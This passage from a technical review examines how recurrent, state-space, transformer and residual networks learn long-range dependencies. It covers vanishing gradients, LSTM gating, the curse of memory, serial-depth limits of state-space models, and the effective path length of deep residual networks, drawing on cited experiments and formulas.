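| Bach chorales (loss, lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
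| Labelling words in flight queries (F1 score, higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Next word, Wikipedia (perplexity, lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Next character, news (bits, lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

A stable network can't have long-term memory. Miller and Hardt therefore conclude that where the stable and unconstrained versions did equally well, either the task didn't need such memory or the unconstrained network didn't have it, though the comparison can't distinguish between these two explanations.

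The LSTM language models were the exception, and the stability constraint made them clearly worse. Miller and Hardt call this gap illusory because, on real text, different states also converged in the unconstrained LSTMs over about 80 characters or 100 words. But a network that forgets over 100 words can keep useful detail for dozens of them, and their constraint makes a network forget much sooner. The constraint was also stricter than stability requires, so the figures don't isolate the effect of a finite memory.

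They also found that gradients vanished with distance in both kinds of network, at the start of training and throughout it, though more slowly in LSTMs. Widening the window brought smaller and smaller gains. One comparison of the learned weights used a 65-step window in place of the full network, because training the full one was impractical, so it couldn't detect anything a network might learn over longer spans.

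### Text, design or training method

A network may use only a short span of past words because distant words help little, because its design makes them hard to use, or because the training method fails to find a good solution. Some of the evidence from Khandelwal and colleagues supports the first explanation. When they changed the number of backpropagation steps, the size of the network or the amount of dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the overall perplexity changed but the span stayed about the same.

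Their experiment with a cache suggests that the text isn't the whole explanation. A cache records the network's past states together with the words that followed them, and makes a word more likely if it followed a similar state earlier. For words that had appeared only in the distant text, perplexity without the cache was 28% higher on the news articles and 53% higher on Wikipedia. So the distant text contained useful information that the LSTM hadn't used. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate the model's behaviour from the characteristics of the language.

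An artificial task can remove this doubt by making the distant information necessary. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018) gave networks ten digits, each from 1 to 8, followed by a long run of zeros, and then had them reproduce the digits. Guessing would get 12.5% right. An LSTM's accuracy fell below 20% before the gap reached 50 steps, and the accuracy of a GRU, a simpler gated network, fell below 20% before the gap reached 200. A convolutional network of the same size scored 100% at every length they tested.

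A convolutional network has no running state. Each layer combines a few earlier positions, and in this design the spacing between those positions doubles from one layer to the next. If each layer combines three positions, nine layers cover 1,023 steps, so the error signal crosses nine layers rather than a thousand time steps. Both kinds of network learned by gradient descent on the same data, so the difference most likely comes from their design. However, the experimenters gave the convolutional networks an advantage by choosing a depth that covered the necessary span.

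One recurrent network, the GRU, did succeed at another such test, which was to add two marked numbers from a sequence of 600. Its error was practically zero, like the convolutional network's, while the LSTM did little better than a constant guess.

On real text, the benefit of a longer memory varied. The LSTM had a lower perplexity than the convolutional network on a small collection of news text (78.9 against 88.7), but a higher one on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia (48.4 against 45.2). The convolutional network also had a much lower perplexity (1,279 against 4,186) on LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels whose last word people can easily guess only if they have read the preceding sentences.

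In *Learning Recurrent Neural Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization*, Martens and Sutskever kept the recurrent design but trained it with an optimiser that accounts for the curvature of the error surface. The trained networks solved artificial tasks with dependencies so long that standard methods had failed on them. The networks could therefore represent a solution that ordinary training hadn't found.

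Better starting weights can also help ordinary gradient descent. In *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015) initialized the recurrent matrix to the identity, so that each unit started by copying its own value. With units that pass positive values unchanged, their simple networks performed about as well as LSTMs on a large language-modelling problem, a speech-recognition test and two artificial long-range tasks.

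*Learning Longer Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) keeps only part of the recurrent matrix close to the identity, so some units change slowly. With this small design change, gradient descent learned longer patterns in natural language. A longer memory can therefore help with ordinary text when a network can form one, and gradient descent can find it.

### Does a vanished gradient predict failure?

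Johnston's main experiment tested the common assumption that a network whose gradient vanishes will learn long-range dependencies poorly. It included about 42,000 training runs with seven recurrent designs on thirty classification tasks. The networks read images one pixel at a time or texts of 500 words. In some versions, Johnston scrambled the order of the inputs or added 1,000 random ones. The runs also differed in learning rate, network size, training length and random starting weights.

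With $g_t$ for the error signal at step $t$ and $T$ for the last step, Johnston measured

$$\log_{10}\frac{\lVert g_1\rVert}{\lVert g_T\rVert}$$

and counted a gradient as vanished only if this was −40.35 or lower, meaning that the signal had shrunk by more than forty orders of magnitude. By that strict standard, 6,472 runs ended with a vanished gradient. Adding up Johnston's counts across the tasks shows how those runs ranked in accuracy among all runs on the same task.

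| Rank in accuracy | Runs with a vanished gradient | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 170 | 2.6% |
| Second quarter | 494 | 7.6% |
| Third quarter | 1,853 | 28.6% |
| Bottom quarter | 3,955 | 61.1% |

The 170 runs in the top quarter show that a vanished gradient does not always prevent learning. But the runs are not spread roughly evenly across the quarters, as they would be if vanishing were unrelated to accuracy, so a vanished gradient is still a strong warning sign.

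Some of the counterexamples may also be weaker evidence than they seem, because the measure compares only the first and last steps, and a network might classify a film review from its closing sentences without using the opening ones. The tasks that end with 1,000 random inputs are the best check, because a network can succeed on them only by carrying information across all 1,000. Of the 1,897 runs on these tasks whose gradients vanished, 8 reached the top quarter.

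Johnston also fitted statistical models to the results. The gradient measure explained only 0.4% of the variation in accuracy during training, but 25% at the end. Adding the measure to a model that already included the network's design, the learning rate and the task raised the explained share from 69% to 71%. Johnston concludes that vanishing gradients are a common symptom of poor learning but don't prevent learning, and that the learning rate matters a great deal. A peer-reviewed version, *Revisiting the problem of learning long-term dependencies in recurrent neural networks* (2025), reaches the same conclusion.

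The small rise from 69% to 71% is weak evidence for that view. The design and the learning rate also affect the gradient, so if a bad choice harms learning by making the gradient vanish, the harm counts as an effect of the choice in the statistical model. A better test would compare runs that share all their settings. Johnston shows ten such runs, differing only in their random starting weights, for each of two combinations of settings. In both sets, the more accurate networks tended to have gradients that faded more. Two examples out of 4,200 combinations can't establish a pattern, but they fit the conflict between storing and learning that Bengio and colleagues described.

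## What lets recurrent networks learn over longer spans, and what limit remains?

Most designs that let recurrent networks learn over longer spans keep the factor that multiplies the error signal at each step close to 1. Attention instead reduces the number of steps the signal has to cross. Both make distant inputs easier to remember, but neither necessarily helps a network carry out a long chain of dependent steps.

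### The LSTM's memory cell

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997). It puts into practice the idea, from Hochreiter's thesis, of units through which the error flows at constant strength. Besides its ordinary state $h_t$, an LSTM keeps a list of numbers called the cell state, $c_t$. In its modern form, each number in that list changes by the rule

$$c_t = i_t\,g_t + f_t\,c_{t-1}$$

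The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content, the candidate $g_t$, enters the cell, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content stays. An output gate sets how much of the cell reaches the ordinary state, which feeds the rest of the network. Each gate is a sigmoid function of the current input and the previous state, so its value lies between 0 and 1.

In an ordinary recurrent network, the error signal passes through a weight matrix and a squashing function at every step. Along the direct route through an LSTM cell, each step only multiplies the signal by the forget gate's value, $f_t$. The 1997 design had no forget gate, so this factor was exactly 1. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added the gate in 2000 so that a network reading a continuous stream could clear old contents from the cell.

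The forget gate sets the time constant over which the stored content and the error signal decay. If the gate stays at a value $f$ close to 1, about 37% of each remains after $1/(1-f)$ steps. A gate at 0.99 therefore leaves about 37% after 100 steps, but only 0.004% after 1,000. Keeping 37% for 1,000 steps takes a gate of 0.999.

The 1997 paper "Long Short-Term Memory" reported that LSTMs learned artificial tasks with gaps of more than 1,000 steps between the relevant input and the answer. These tasks mostly tested storage, because the network had to hold a few symbols or numbers while it read irrelevant input.

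The gates depend on the previous state, so the error signal can also travel back through their weights. The cell adds one dependable route, but on these other routes the signal is repeatedly multiplied by weights and slopes, as in an ordinary network, and can still fade or explode.

### Starting the gates in the right place

A sigmoid gate with a bias of zero starts near 0.5, which leaves less than a thousandth of the signal after ten steps. In *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?* (2018), Tallec and Ollivier interpreted gates as a learned rescaling of time and used that idea to derive better starting values. A forget gate with a bias of $\ln(T-1)$ has a value of $1-1/T$ and so a time constant of $T$ steps. The bias is about 4.6 for 100 steps and 6.9 for 1,000. Their method, Chrono initialisation, draws a different $T$ for each unit, up to the longest span the engineer expects to matter,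 so the network starts with a mixture of short and long memories.

### Recurrences that preserve length

Another approach is to constrain the recurrent matrix to be orthogonal or unitary. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, and a unitary matrix does the same for complex vectors. All their singular values are 1, so in a linear network the error signal keeps its length over any number of steps. The identity matrix that Le and colleagues used as a starting point is a special case, although they let training change it.

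The guarantee is weaker in a network with a squashing function, because the function's slopes still shrink the signal. Perfect preservation also lets irrelevant inputs accumulate in the state, whereas a gated network can discard information in some units while keeping it in others.

### Linear state-space models

State-space models remove the squashing function from the recurrence altogether. Each layer updates its state by

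$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$$

and the network applies nonlinear functions only between layers. If $A$ is diagonal, every unit has its own factor $\lambda$, and engineers can choose the range of memory lengths directly. S4, an early and influential design, derives its update from a differential equation. The Linear Recurrent Unit, or LRU, is a simpler version that sets the factors directly.

Mamba, a later design, lets the input control how much each unit forgets. At each step, it multiplies the unit's memory by $e^{\delta_t a}$, where $a$ is a learned constant and $\delta_t$ depends on the current input. With $a=-1$, an unimportant token might produce a $\delta_t$ of 0.01 and leave 99% of the memory, while a token that starts a new topic might produce a $\delta_t$ of 5 and leave less than 1%.

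Path-X is a standard test of long memory in which a network reads an image one pixel at a time, 16,384 pixels in all, and decides whether a path connects two dots. Gu, Goel and Ré reported in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2022) that S4, a recurrent design trained by gradient descent, solved the task, on which earlier models had done no better than chance. This is strong evidence that the short spans of older LSTM language models do not reflect a general limit on gradient descent.

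### Attention as a shortcut through time

In a recurrent network, the error signal from token 1,000 has to pass back through 999 updates to reach token 1. In a transformer with 30 layers, attention lets the signal cross that distance within a single layer, and it never has to pass through more than 30 layers. But attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation needed for these comparisons.

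Attention shortens the path between distant tokens but doesn't add serial depth. If a table of pointers appeared 1,000 tokens ago, attention can fetch the entry in slot 3 in one operation. But each entry gives the next slot to read, so following a chain of five pointers takes as many dependent lookups as it would if the table were in the previous sentence.

### Long memory makes parameters sensitive

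Obstacles to learning over long spans remain even when the error signal does not vanish. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024) show in *Recurrent neural networks* that as a network's memory lengthens, its output becomes increasingly sensitive to small changes in its parameters, even if no gradient explodes from one step to the next. They call this the curse of memory.

A recurrent network reuses its parameters at every step, so a small change to one of them alters every update to the network's state. The effects of these changes soon fade if the network has a short memory, but hundreds of them can add up in the state if it has a long one.

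The simplest example is a single linear unit:

$$h_{t+1} = \lambda h_t + x_{t+1}, \qquad |\lambda|<1$$

Differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{dh_{t+1}}{d\lambda} = \lambda\,\frac{dh_t}{d\lambda} + h_t$$

The state is a fading sum of past inputs, and its sensitivity is a fading sum of past states. Lengthening the memory therefore enlarges the sensitivity twice over. For white-noise input, meaning independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average squares settle at

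$$E[h^2]=\frac{1}{1-\lambda^2}, \qquad E\!\left[\left(\frac{dh}{d\lambda}\right)^{2}\right]=\frac{1+\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3}$$

| $\lambda$ | Average squared state | Average squared sensitivity | Change in $\lambda$ that moves the state by about 7% of its typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 264 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 251,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 250 million | 0.0001 |

Each tenfold increase in memory length makes the safe change in $\lambda$ about ten times smaller. Correlated inputs, which are common in real data, make the problem worse. If the input is a single random number repeated at every step, the average squared sensitivity at $\lambda=0.99$ is 100 million.

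Even this one-unit network is hard to train. Zucchet and Orvieto plotted the loss of one unit learning to copy another that has a long memory. The loss is nearly flat far from the right value of $\lambda$, because of vanishing gradients, and forms a steep, narrow valley around that value, because of the curse of memory. A learning rate large enough to cross the flat region will tend to overshoot the valley.

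### Why separate memory units are easier to train

Two changes bring the sensitivity of a single unit under control. Multiplying the inputs by $\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$ keeps the average squared state at 1 for white-noise input. The network can also learn a different number, $\nu$, from which it calculates

$$\lambda = e^{-e^{\nu}}$$

Equal steps in $\nu$ change the memory length by the same proportion, so the corresponding steps in $\lambda$ shrink as $\lambda$ approaches 1. With both changes, and with the input scale held fixed when taking the derivative, the average squared sensitivity to $\nu$ is about 0.45 at $\lambda=0.9$ and 0.50 at $\lambda=0.99$. The correction is exact only for certain inputs, and some of the growth remains when inputs are correlated.

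The LRU uses this scheme. The sigmoid in a forget gate has a similar effect, since moving the gate from 0.99 to 0.999 means increasing its bias by about 2.3.

Rescaling works best in a diagonal network, where each memory factor belongs to one unit. In a fully connected linear network, the memory factors are the eigenvalues of the recurrent matrix, and each entry of the matrix typically affects all of them. The weights may therefore be hard to adjust even when an orthogonal matrix keeps the error signal from fading or exploding.

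Zucchet and Orvieto tested the idea by training networks to imitate randomly generated linear networks of ten units, whose memory factors they controlled. They compared a fully connected linear network with an LRU, both with 64 units, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The LRU had about a tenth as many parameters but did much better when the memories were long.

They then converted one design into the other in stages. Most of the improvement came from splitting the recurrent matrix into small independent blocks. The split slightly reduced what the network could represent, so its benefit probably came from easier training.

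An analysis of networks with four units suggested why. In both designs, the loss curved very steeply in some directions. In the diagonal network, a few individual parameters accounted for these directions. Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, could take tiny steps with those parameters and larger ones with the rest. In the fully connected network, the steep directions involved many parameters at once, so Adam had to take small steps almost everywhere. Diagonal connections therefore make the sensitivity easier for Adam to handle, but don't remove it.

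Some of the problem remains even in an LRU. Its memory factors are complex numbers, which rotate the state as well as shrink it, and the state becomes extremely sensitive to the angle of rotation as memory lengthens. Rescaling the angle to compensate made learning harder. Adding more units also weakens Adam's advantage, because the units' memory factors lie closer together and the steep directions start to mix.

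The theory covers linear, diagonal networks, and Zucchet and Orvieto's tests on language data used only networks that had not yet been trained. In four-block networks set up to predict the next token, increasing the memory length made gradients grow sharply in a plain diagonal design but left them steady in a GRU with Chrono initialisation. These measurements support the proposed mechanism but do not show how much it affects a trained language model.

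### How much data a distant event needs

The gradient from a distant event may also be stable but too small to detect against random variation in the training data. *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2026) defines the longest learnable lag, $\mathcal{H}_N$, as the greatest number of steps back at which the gradient signal can still be distinguished from noise, given $N$ training sequences.

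The calculation starts from an envelope, $f(\ell)$. For each unit, Livi estimates how strongly the gates and the optimiser together weight a contribution from $\ell$ steps back, then adds up the absolute values. The number of sequences needed to detect that contribution grows as

$$N(\ell) \propto f(\ell)^{-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}$$

where $\alpha$ describes how often the noise takes extreme values. For ordinary bell-curve noise, $\alpha=2$ and $\kappa=2$, so half the signal needs four times as much data. If extreme values are more common and $\alpha=1.5$, then $\kappa=3$ and half the signal needs eight times as much.

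The benefit of more data depends on how the envelope falls with distance. If the noise follows a bell curve and the signal shrinks by 1% per step, ten times as much data adds about 115 steps to the longest learnable lag, whether that lag was 100 or 1,000 steps before. If the signal instead falls in proportion to $1/\ell$, ten times as much data multiplies the longest lag by about 3.2. A mixture of memory lengths can produce a slower decay, because units with long memories still carry a signal after the others' signals have faded.

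Livi trained five gated designs, each with 256 units, on an artificial task. Each sequence had 1,536 steps of random input, and the target was a weighted sum of inputs from 64, 128, 256, 384, 512 and 768 steps earlier, plus some noise. Livi then froze the networks and estimated the longest lag at which the signal would be at least twenty times the noise.

| Gating | Decay of the envelope | Average longest lag with 25,600 sequences |
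|---|---|---|
| One constant gate value | Exponential, about 5% per step | 316 |
| One learned gate shared by all units | Exponential, about 7% per step | 162 |
| A learned gate for each unit | Roughly $\ell^{-1.5}$ | 687 |
| GRU | Roughly $\ell^{-0.95}$ | 763 |
| LSTM | Slow exponential, about 0.4% per step | 768, the longest tested |

The LSTM's result came from a small minority of its units, which had time constants much longer than the typical value of about two steps. The LSTM also had much less gradient noise than the GRU, which helped make weak signals detectable.

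All the networks trained on 8,000 sequences, and Livi calculated the lags for other amounts of data afterwards, so the experiment didn't test whether a network trained on more data would learn longer dependencies. A detectable signal is necessary for learning but not sufficient, and Livi doesn't report how accurately each network used the distant inputs. The GRU's gates were initially set to keep about 95% of its state at each step and the LSTM's about 50%, so the table doesn't compare the designs under equal conditions.

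Livi's analysis makes the argument about vanishing gradients more precise. If the signal fades exponentially, collecting more data is a very inefficient way to learn from distant events. Changing the gates can help much more, because it can change how quickly the signal fades. The network is still trained by gradient descent in either case.

### Remembering 1,000 steps or computing 1,000 steps

Holding a number unchanged for 1,000 time steps takes a long memory but very little serial depth. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that a network can have a long memory and still have little serial depth.

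The test case is keeping track of five objects that change places. Suppose a ball is under the cup in position 1. If someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, and then those in positions 3 and 5, the ball ends up in position 5. If the swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up in position 3. To find the ball after a long series of swaps, a network has to combine them in the right order. Similar problems arise in following chess moves written as pairs of squares and in working out the value of a variable in a computer program.

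S4 and Mamba appear well suited to such problems because they update a state at every step. But their updates are linear, so the state after $t$ steps is equal to a sum:

$$h_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t}\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} A_k\Big) B_j x_j$$

A computer can calculate every term of the sum from the inputs without first computing the state at step $t-1$. In Mamba, each $A_k$ is diagonal, so the products require only ordinary multiplication of numbers, which can be done in any order. In S4, $A$ is the same at every step, so the product is a power of one matrix.

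Merrill and colleagues prove that a circuit of fixed depth can do all these calculations for a sequence of any length, provided it gets wider as the sequence grows. The same is true of a transformer's calculations. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹. Most researchers believe that fixed-depth circuits cannot solve these hardest problems, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no S4, Mamba or transformer model with a fixed number of layers can track the objects correctly through swap sequences of every length in a single pass.

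An ordinary recurrent network can track the arrangement through a series of swaps with one layer. It applies a nonlinear function at every step, so it can compute the new arrangement from the old one and the latest swap.

The experimental results matched the theory. Merrill and colleagues trained an ordinary recurrent network, a transformer, S4 and Mamba to combine sequences of rearrangements, and recorded how many layers each needed to exceed 90% accuracy. The recurrent network needed only one layer at every length tested, up to roughly 20 elements. The other three needed more layers as the sequences grew.

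These designs also needed more layers on an easier task in which order still mattered, even though fixed-depth circuits can solve that task in principle. Either the designs cannot represent the fixed-depth solution or it is hard to find through training.

The recurrent network's success is direct evidence that gradient descent can learn a computation whose steps build on one another. However, the training data gave the correct running result after every element, so the network could learn the update from one-step corrections, without the error signal having to propagate back through many steps. Learning the same computation from the final answer alone would be a harder test.

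The task also requires less serial depth than its length suggests, because a shortcut like the one in the pointer task reduces 1,000 swaps to ten dependent rounds. Merrill and colleagues still call the problem "inherently sequential" because no fixed number of rounds is believed to be enough for every length.

### The trade-off between training and computation

The linear, diagonal updates that make state-space models easy to train over long spans also restrict their serial computation. S4's success on Path-X shows that a model can retain information across 16,384 inputs, but a stack of S4 layers doesn't need 16,384 dependent steps to process them.

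Merrill and colleagues show two ways to restore the missing ability. The first applies a nonlinear function at every update, which turns the model back into an ordinary recurrent network and makes it hard to run in parallel. The second uses each input to determine a full transition matrix rather than a diagonal one. In their experiments, an S4 model modified in this second way learned to combine the rearrangements with a single layer, as the recurrent network did. A computer can still multiply this model's matrices in parallel rounds.

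The full matrices bring back the risk that gradients will vanish or explode. Merrill and colleagues therefore initialized them close to the identity, so that the network at first passed most of its state along unchanged. That was enough for their short sequences, but it remains an open question whether such a design works for large language models. In standard S4, Mamba and transformer models, a longer chain of dependent steps within one pass requires more layers.

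## How much of a very deep residual network does training use?

Extra layers allow a longer chain of dependent steps, but training may not produce one. Some of the earliest evidence came from image-recognition networks, because residual blocks let engineers train them with more than a hundred layers. *Residual Networks*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, reports that a plain 34-layer network did worse than a plain 18-layer one on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But a 34-layer residual network beat its 18-layer counterpart by nearly three percentage points, so its extra layers were useful.

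Veit, Wilber and Belongie argued in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) that extra layers help by adding many short routes through the network, and that training barely uses the long ones. Belrose and Pope's claim that modern networks are ensembles of shallower ones is a version of this idea.

### From blocks to paths

Write $f_i$ for the function in block $i$ and $y_0$ for the input to the first block. Two blocks in a row compute

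$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

At each block, information can go through the block's function or skip it. Two blocks therefore give four possible paths, and $n$ blocks give $2^n$. A network of 54 blocks has about 18 quadrillion paths. One path goes through all 54 functions, 54 paths go through only one, and the average path goes through 27. More than 95% of paths go through between 19 and 35.

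This picture describes the gradient exactly, but not the network's output. In the paper's published NIPS (2016) reviews, one reviewer pointed out that the output splits into $2^n$ separate paths only if the functions are linear. Suppose $f_1(x)=x$, $f_2(x)=x^2$ and the input is 1. Then $f_2$ receives $1+f_1(1)=2$ and returns 4. If the two routes into $f_2$ were separate, it would return 1 for each, or 2 in total.

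The output of a 54-block residual network is the sum of the original input and one contribution from each block, 55 terms in all. The last block's contribution can depend on all 53 blocks before it.

The gradient does split into paths. If $F_i$ is the Jacobian of $f_i$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents the skip connection, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_0} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_n}\,(I+F_n)(I+F_{n-1})\cdots(I+F_1)$$

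Multiplying out the brackets gives $2^n$ terms, one for each path. A path that crosses three blocks contributes a product of three Jacobians, however many blocks it skips.

### Deleting and shuffling blocks

Veit and colleagues trained a residual network with 54 blocks, or 110 layers, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They then deleted one block at a time, leaving only its skip connection, and tested the network without retraining it. Most deletions made no noticeable difference, but deleting any of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution hurt performance modestly. A 66-block network trained on ImageNet behaved similarly. In a 15-layer VGG network, a conventional design without skip connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance.

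Deleting more blocks at random raised the error smoothly, from about 6% for the intact network to roughly 20% with ten blocks missing, and performance fell severely with 20 missing. Swapping randomly chosen pairs of blocks also raised the error smoothly as the order became more disturbed.

Veit and colleagues took this smooth decline as a sign of an ensemble, which gets slightly worse each time it loses a member. They explained the network's resilience by the survival of short paths. If someone deletes $d$ blocks out of $n$, the share of paths of length $x$ that remains is

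$$\binom{n-d}{x}\Big/\binom{n}{x}$$

Removing ten of the 54 blocks leaves 34% of the paths that cross five blocks, 8% of those that cross 11 and 0.04% of those that cross 27.

Another NIPS reviewer proposed the simpler explanation that each block's output is small compared with the running sum it is added to, and had confirmed this in separate experiments on deep residual networks. Removing one block will therefore rarely change the network's answer, whether or not the paths form an ensemble. The reviewer also noted that if they did, the ensemble could be an "echo chamber" in which every member votes the same way.

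The same reviewer observed that a block could add a constant to everything it passes on, and later blocks could learn to expect that constant. Removing the block would then damage the network even though the constant carries no information about the image. Most deletions did little harm, so the blocks evidently don't depend on each other much in this way.

### Refining an answer step by step

A chain of dependent steps can also survive deletion if each step improves an estimate. Newton's method for finding the square root of 2 is a simple example. It fits the form of a residual block, with

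$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{2}{x}-x\right)$$

Starting from 1, successive blocks produce 1.5, 1.41667, 1.414216 and 1.41421356. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so this is a serial computation. But in a network of 54 such blocks, deleting ten or changing their order would not affect the answer, because the blocks are identical and the first four already reach it to eight decimal places.

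In *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2017) proposed that neighbouring blocks in a residual network keep refining the same set of features instead of building a new and more abstract set at every layer. Jastrzębski and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, found a mixture, with early blocks doing more to build new features and later ones doing more to refine them.

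Refinement would explain why most of Veit and colleagues' deletions did little harm, and why deleting the blocks that reduce resolution did more, since those blocks change the form of the features instead of adjusting their values. But the ensemble explanation predicts much the same results for ordinary blocks, so the deletion experiments can't distinguish between the two.

A network that applies one block repeatedly is a better test of whether repeating a single operation is enough. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) compares such networks with ordinary residual networks, in which each block has its own parameters. On CIFAR-10, 15-layer models that reused a block performed almost exactly as well as an ordinary 15-layer network, despite having 12 million parameters instead of 31 million. On ImageNet and a set of house-number images, the two kinds of network also followed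 similar trends as depth increased.

This result shows that the extra layers don't have to perform different operations. It fits the refinement view, but a repeated block can do more than refine an estimate. In the pointer task, repeating the same lookup five times produces a new slot number each time, and skipping one lookup gives the wrong answer. How much accuracy a network loses when blocks are deleted therefore depends on its task as well as its depth. Image classifiers may lose especially little, because an image usually contains many clues to its class.

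### Measuring the gradient along each path

The estimate of how far the training signal travels came from a separate experiment. Veit and colleagues took the trained 54-block network and measured the gradient on paths of each length $k$:

1. They ran a batch of images forward through the whole network.
2. On the way back, they chose $k$ blocks at random. The gradient could pass only through the functions in those blocks and only through the skip connections in the others.
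3. They recorded the length of the gradient that reached the input, and took 1,000 such measurements for each value of $k$.
4. They multiplied the average for each length by the number of paths of that length.

The gradient on a single path shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it crossed. Medium and long paths far outnumber short ones, but not by enough to make up for this loss. Almost all of the total gradient came from paths that crossed between 5 and 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up only 0.45% of all paths. By this measure, the network's effective path length is about a fifth of its depth.

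A simple calculation, which isn't in the paper, reproduces that range. Suppose every block passes on a quarter of the gradient that enters its function. The total weight on paths of length $k$ is then

$$\binom{54}{k}\left(\tfrac14\right)^k$$

Dividing by the sum over all lengths gives a binomial distribution with 54 trials and a probability of $\tfrac14/(1+\tfrac14)=\tfrac15$. Its mean is 10.8 and its standard deviation is 2.9. About 97% of the weight falls on lengths from 5 to 17.

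By the same calculation, if each of the $n$ blocks passes on a fraction $p$ of the gradient, the mean path length is $np/(1+p)$, which depends strongly on $p$.

| Share of the gradient that each block passes on | Mean path length with 54 blocks | Mean path length with 540 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 49 |
| 0.25 | 10.8 | 108 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 180 |
| 1 | 27 | 270 |

If the share stays the same, the effective path length grows in proportion to the number of blocks. The figure of 5 to 17 therefore describes one network, and there is no reason to treat it as an upper limit for gradient descent.

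### Paths that cancel

Adding up the sizes of the gradients on different paths ignores the fact that they can point in different directions and partly or completely cancel. Newton's method is an extreme case. Near the square root of 2, the derivative of each block's function is −1 and the derivative of its skip connection is 1. The sum is zero, so no gradient gets through the block. Adding sizes, however, would give all $2^{54}$ paths equal weight and suggest that a large amount of gradient was travelling along paths of about 27 blocks.

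The gradient sizes in the quarter-strength example also add up to an implausible total, about 171,000 times the gradient on the path that skips every block. If the gradients on different paths pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would be only about five times that one gradient. The mean path length would then be weighted by squared size, and would fall from 10.8 blocks to 3.2.

Cancellation could therefore make the important paths even shorter than Veit and colleagues estimated, or longer if the gradients on short paths cancel more than those on long ones. It affects their range of 5 to 17 blocks, which comes from adding the paths together, but not the measurement of how quickly the gradient fades along a single path.

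The measurement also covers only the gradient that reaches the network's input at the end of training. Gradients take shorter paths from the output to the parameters of later blocks, since fewer blocks lie in between. One NIPS reviewer noted that a gradient may be small because a layer has already learned what it needs to, and suggested plotting the gradients against the error during training.

*The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (Littwin and Wolf, 2016) analyses theoretically how the ensemble of paths changes during training. In this analysis, most of the weight initially lies on paths shorter than half the network's depth, but longer paths gain weight as training proceeds, mainly because of the scaling that normalisation layers apply to the blocks' outputs. In the simple calculation, this would correspond to an increase in the share $p$.

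### Training on 23 blocks at a time

To check whether long paths are necessary, Veit and colleagues trained another 54-block network from scratch, using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of images. The average path therefore crossed 11.5 blocks, and none crossed more than 23. The network's error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for one trained in the usual way, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

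The procedure is a form of stochastic depth, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2016. It trains a random selection of blocks on each batch, then uses all of them at test time. Because the selection keeps changing, each block has to be useful in many combinations. Veit and colleagues found that a network trained with stochastic depth was only slightly more resilient to having blocks deleted than an ordinary one.

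The retraining result is good evidence that the network can learn to classify these images without sending a signal through all 54 blocks. But each batch still went through 23 blocks in sequence, so the experiment doesn't show that a much shallower network would do as well. The match with the original gradient distribution is also loose. If the blocks in the retrained network passed on a quarter of the gradient too, the gradient-weighted mean path length would be 4.6 blocks, not the intended 11.5.

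We also can't infer from an equally good result on images how the method would do on a task that requires many exact steps. A network that must follow 54 pointers may need a particular block for each step. If so, removing 31 blocks at random during training would disrupt almost every chain.

### What a short gradient path can train

Suppose a residual network follows the earlier chain of pointers (3, 7, 2, 9, 4, 6) with five blocks. Each block reads the latest slot number and writes the next into an unused part of the residual stream. If the fifth block wrongly writes 5 instead of 6, the gradient can reach it without passing through any other block. The resulting update changes how the fifth block responds to a 4, which it receives only because the first four blocks have done their lookups. A very short gradient path can therefore train one step of a five-step computation.

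The formula for the gradient shows why this works in general. If $\theta_j$ stands for the parameters of block $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_n}\,(I+F_n)\cdots(I+F_{j+1})\;\frac{\partial f_j(y_{j-1})}{\partial \theta_j}$$

The shortest path replaces every bracket with $I$, but its last factor still depends on $y_{j-1}$, the result of all the earlier blocks. Each Jacobian $F_i$ likewise depends on $y_{i-1}$. Blocks that a path skips in the backward pass still contribute to the forward pass.

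A network can even have a serial depth of five and an effective path length of zero. Suppose the lookups ignore small errors, so that an input of 3.1 or 2.9 counts as 3. A tiny change in a block's input then doesn't change the output of the block's function, so the function's derivative is zero. Gradient can pass through the network only along the skip connections. The network still performs five lookups in order, and a large change in the first slot number would change the final answer.

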